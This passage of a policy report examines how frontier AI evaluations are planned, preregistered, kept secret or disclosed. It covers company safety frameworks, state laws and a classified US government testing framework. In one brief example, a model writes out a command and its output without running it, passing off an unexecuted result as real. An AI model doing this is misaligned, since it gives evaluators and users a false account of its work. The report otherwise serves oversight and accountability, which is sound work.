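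Under another criterion, the report should state what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, information that Stein-Perlman found missing from reports in 2025. For full credit, it must also state whether the company registered its interpretation beforehand. Read literally, this means a company that registered nothing could still get full credit by saying so. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, noting that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet the standard as long as readers can see the flaws. STREAM still encourages planning, because a company can't easily reconstruct afterwards how hard its human participants tried or how often its graders agreed.

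The US standards body NIST has published voluntary guidance for the planning stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later draft with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations.

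The International Network builds on AI 800-2 and is more specific about elicitation. It recommends that whenever evaluators adjust a prompt or setting, they record "what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results". It also recommends that they use a power calculation to choose the number of test items, if they can. But the Network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most questions about agents to other guides. For the hospital test, evaluators would need other guidance on the threshold and the scaffold.

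| Guidance | Stage it covers | What developers must settle before testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Planning, testing and release | Signatories: risk scenarios. They must also set risk tiers and acceptance criteria before the final assessment. |
| STREAM | The report | Nothing, but the report must reveal whether thresholds came first |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Planning, testing and reporting | Nothing binding; advice on objectives and benchmarks |
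| International Network | Planning and testing | Nothing binding; recommends full preregistration |

### The case for secrecy and flexibility

Publishing the tasks can ruin a test. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract hidden text from a file. It wrote out a command and the command's correct output without running it, evidently because the challenge was in its training data. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A detailed public plan might also help later models recognise the test.

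Some tasks are dangerous in themselves. A question about making a virus more harmful could give an attacker ideas, and a good model answer would be more dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except any that would alert attackers to a new kind of threat.

These are strong reasons to keep the tasks private, but not the whole plan. In the hospital plan, the company would have to hide the layout and flaws of the networks, and perhaps some details of the containment. It could safely publish the decision, the number of runs, the token limit, the scoring rule and the threshold. Even for a biological test, McCaslin and colleagues show how to publish a sample question with the pathogen and method blacked out, so readers can still judge how demanding the question is.

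The argument for flexibility is harder to answer. Suppose that on 10 March, halfway through the hospital test, someone publishes a scaffold that doubles models' success on similar networks. If the evaluators stick to the plan, their result will be out of date by the time they report it, but if they may change anything, the plan no longer prevents them from choosing methods that give the result they want. A new kind of attack could cause the same problem, and this was one reason Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance.

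Carro and colleagues treat a plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and ask evaluators to document and justify every departure from it. The hospital evaluators could finish the planned runs, repeat the test with the new scaffold, and report both results, labelling the second as unplanned. The company would then act on the more worrying result. For any other change, the record should include the date and whether anyone had already seen results from the test networks. Correcting a scoring rule after three successes needs a much better explanation than correcting it before the first run, which is routine.

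If parts of the plan must stay private, the company can file the full plan with an outside body before testing. McCaslin and colleagues accept registration with a credible third party in place of a public statement, and in their model answer a fictional company sends its thresholds to the British and American testing institutes. The outside body can also confirm in the final report that it has seen the details the company withheld. If the company doesn't want to hand over the plan yet, it can publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the file. When the company later shows the plan to a reviewer, the reviewer can recompute the code to check that the file hasn't changed.

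Even with a hash, a company could prepare five plans with different thresholds and reveal only the one that suits the result. An outside body could prevent this by accepting one plan per test and keeping a dated public register, so that a missing report would be as visible as a bad one. The body would also have to say publicly when a company departed from its plan. That may be difficult for a government institute that relies on companies' goodwill for access to their next models.

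## Have those who announced evaluations said which ones they will run?

Most have not said which evaluations they will run. Companies' policies usually describe the level of ability that would worry them but leave the choice of tests until a model is ready. The United States government has a classified benchmark and a testing framework that it refuses to publish.

### What companies promised in 2024

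At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Google DeepMind published its first framework that month. DeepMind wrote that it "will define a set of evaluations" to warn before a model became dangerous, with a specific result on each that would raise the alarm. It aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. DeepMind published this schedule before it said what the tests were.

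Later that year Stein-Perlman compared what developers were doing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already tested for several dangers and published broadly similar reports. Meta ran some tests, but they covered few dangers and used very weak elicitation. Microsoft had a board to review the safety of releases but no apparent plan for evaluations, and xAI, Amazon and others seemed to be doing nothing. Stein-Perlman ranked DeepMind first, but only tentatively, because the comparison largely left out the quality of individual tests. Even DeepMind's tests didn't match its promises well, because it sorted its published tests into different categories from the danger levels in its framework and hadn't fixed the scores that would count as dangerous.

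Twelve companies eventually published a framework, as they had promised in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. Several of these companies release their models' files, which they can't withdraw if someone later finds a dangerous ability, so their lack of any announced plan is more serious.

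### How specific are the published frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 75% for substantial detail and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two more researchers then reviewed every score.

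The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, for an average of 34%, the highest of the twelve. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54% overall.

The overall scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. The results on individual criteria are more informative about testing.

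- *Justifying elicitation.* OpenAI scored 90% for describing several ways to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%. Five companies scored 0% because they showed no awareness that elicitation should match what attackers can do.
- *Numerical capability thresholds.* Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less. They typically promised to act on "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful.
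- *Frequency of testing.* Anthropic scored 100% for setting intervals in both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

OpenAI's 90% is a score for the written description of its methods. It doesn't show that OpenAI used them well on any particular model, because Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and didn't check what companies did.

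Companies can do less than they promise, or more. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August, dropped them. Google DeepMind probably tests more than it promises. It scored 20%, just below Meta's 21%, because Meta wrote out its threat scenarios while DeepMind more often used wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do, DeepMind had 20% and Meta 5%.

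SaferAI may have a conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

### What five companies settle in advance

The table describes the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and xAI, Google DeepMind's of April 2026 and Anthropic's of July 2026.

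| Company | Tests | Timing | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated tests, each with a warning score chosen beforehand | Publishes its main findings with major releases | A High or Critical rating. One AI research trigger is a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic | No "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide | Risk Reports, which appeared in February and August 2026 | Thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems and automated research |
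| Google DeepMind | Individual tasks appear in reports on each model | Periodic risk assessments for models at a "tracked" level | A critical level requires a full safety case |
| Meta | One example is solving complex hacking puzzles as well as a professional | Periodic threat-modelling exercises, with no stated interval | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
| xAI | Describes five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI | Regular reviews of its own compliance | The company "may" shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

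OpenAI's trigger for AI research is in principle the easiest to check because it is a number. But the trigger requires faster progress to last several months, so no test before release could show whether a new model meets it.

Meta's scenarios include one close to the hospital attack, in which a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and holds it to ransom without human help. If Meta's model reached the hospital's records server in 10% of runs, outsiders still couldn't predict whether Meta would stop. Meta promises to stop only if its own model makes the attack possible, so it would have to decide whether 10% is reliable enough and whether criminals could do the same with another tool.

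The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses. Anthropic's allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival developed an equally dangerous model without such safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. The response therefore depends on other companies' releases, which no test of the model can measure.

Companies have a good reason not to list tests in a policy meant to last for years, because tests saturate, as OpenAI's hacking puzzles did. That reason doesn't apply to a list for a particular model, which a company could publish shortly before testing without changing its general policy. At present, readers usually learn the details from the system card, after the company has seen the scores and made its decision.

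### Does the law require particular tests?

California's frontier AI law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, even if they don't publish them. The Code also has detailed rules on elicitation and outside evaluators, but under both systems the developer chooses the tests.

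California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promises to test its model on 60 practice networks clearly breaks its promise if it uses 40, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can defend almost anything. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

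A company can also put its detailed promises outside its compliance document. Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. If California's fines apply only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could break a promise in the more detailed policy without risking a fine.

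New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have to register with the state beforehand, which lets officials know which companies the law covers but gives them no test results.

### The American government's unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had abandoned an earlier draft in May. That draft gave the government access to new models for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and the final order cut this to at most 30.

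The order gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show them these models. The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe it as the period before public release, which happens later. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

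The benchmark covers only hacking, and the order doesn't ask for tests for scheming or for help with biological weapons. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also finds, based on leaks, that the framework misses many of the main AI safety concerns.

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials told the government's civilian testing centre, now called CAISSI, to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the centre continued to test models internally.

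That month, the government also acted without the new framework. It placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The testing centre seems to have tested Mythos 5 only days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the centre's findings had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme therefore knew that the government might block its model, but not which test result would lead to that.

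On Monday 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House would show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

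Nobody has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders don't know which tests the agencies ran or how Astra performed.

### The attempt to obtain the records

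The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). By mid-September, the White House science office had released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

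Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

On 29 September, while the case continued, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". These are all oversight measures, so a company could adopt them without naming any test it will run.

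On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found on the AI testing framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The agencies withheld it under three exemptions, for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

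By November the civilian centre had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing its own research. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political officials could soften or bury the centre's findings. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Scale AI published the DualChem chemistry benchmark with the centre in October, but Scale's results are no substitute for the government's own findings on a model that is about to be released.

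### Which parts need to be secret?

The White House argues that national-security tests may contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quotes a spokesperson as saying that even when material isn't classified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The argument is convincing for the hacking tasks themselves but much weaker for what Protect Democracy requested. The group wants to know the rules of the scheme and who takes part, and none of the four categories in its request includes the tasks. The framework might still contain sensitive details, such as how agencies protect a model that a company has lent them. The government could black out any such passages, but it says it can't release even part of any record.

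Some critics worry more about abuse than about the quality of the tests. Under the order, the government helps choose which organisations get a powerful model early. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration. Published criteria would make such abuse easier to detect.

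Others doubt that the agencies would notice their own mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order does have the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency share the work of building the benchmark, but no one outside the government checks the result.

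The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the tests. These centres already have the security clearances and take no money from AI companies. Government agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

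The second proposal would be easy to adopt, because criteria for choosing a hospital or a bank reveal nothing about the tests. The first would probably catch technical errors such as a badly chosen token limit. However, these centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they would be less independent of the agencies whose benchmark they were checking than of the AI companies. The public still wouldn't see the results.

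### Would embedded evaluators fill the gap?

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators embedded in a company could have more time and better access than outside testers usually get. They could follow a model through training, read transcripts, and test internal systems that customers never see. This would be especially useful for evaluating AI research capabilities and scheming, where the danger can begin before release.

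Such access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn anything. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression, and none scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or help design the tests. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is a better precedent, since METR published its own assessment.

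To make their pledges checkable, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to specify who the evaluators are, when they get each model, whether they may train it, and what they can publish without permission. The companies would also need a written plan for each test. In the hospital example, an embedded evaluator could confirm that the team had run all 60 networks and counted every success only if the company had committed to 60 networks and a scoring rule before the test began.
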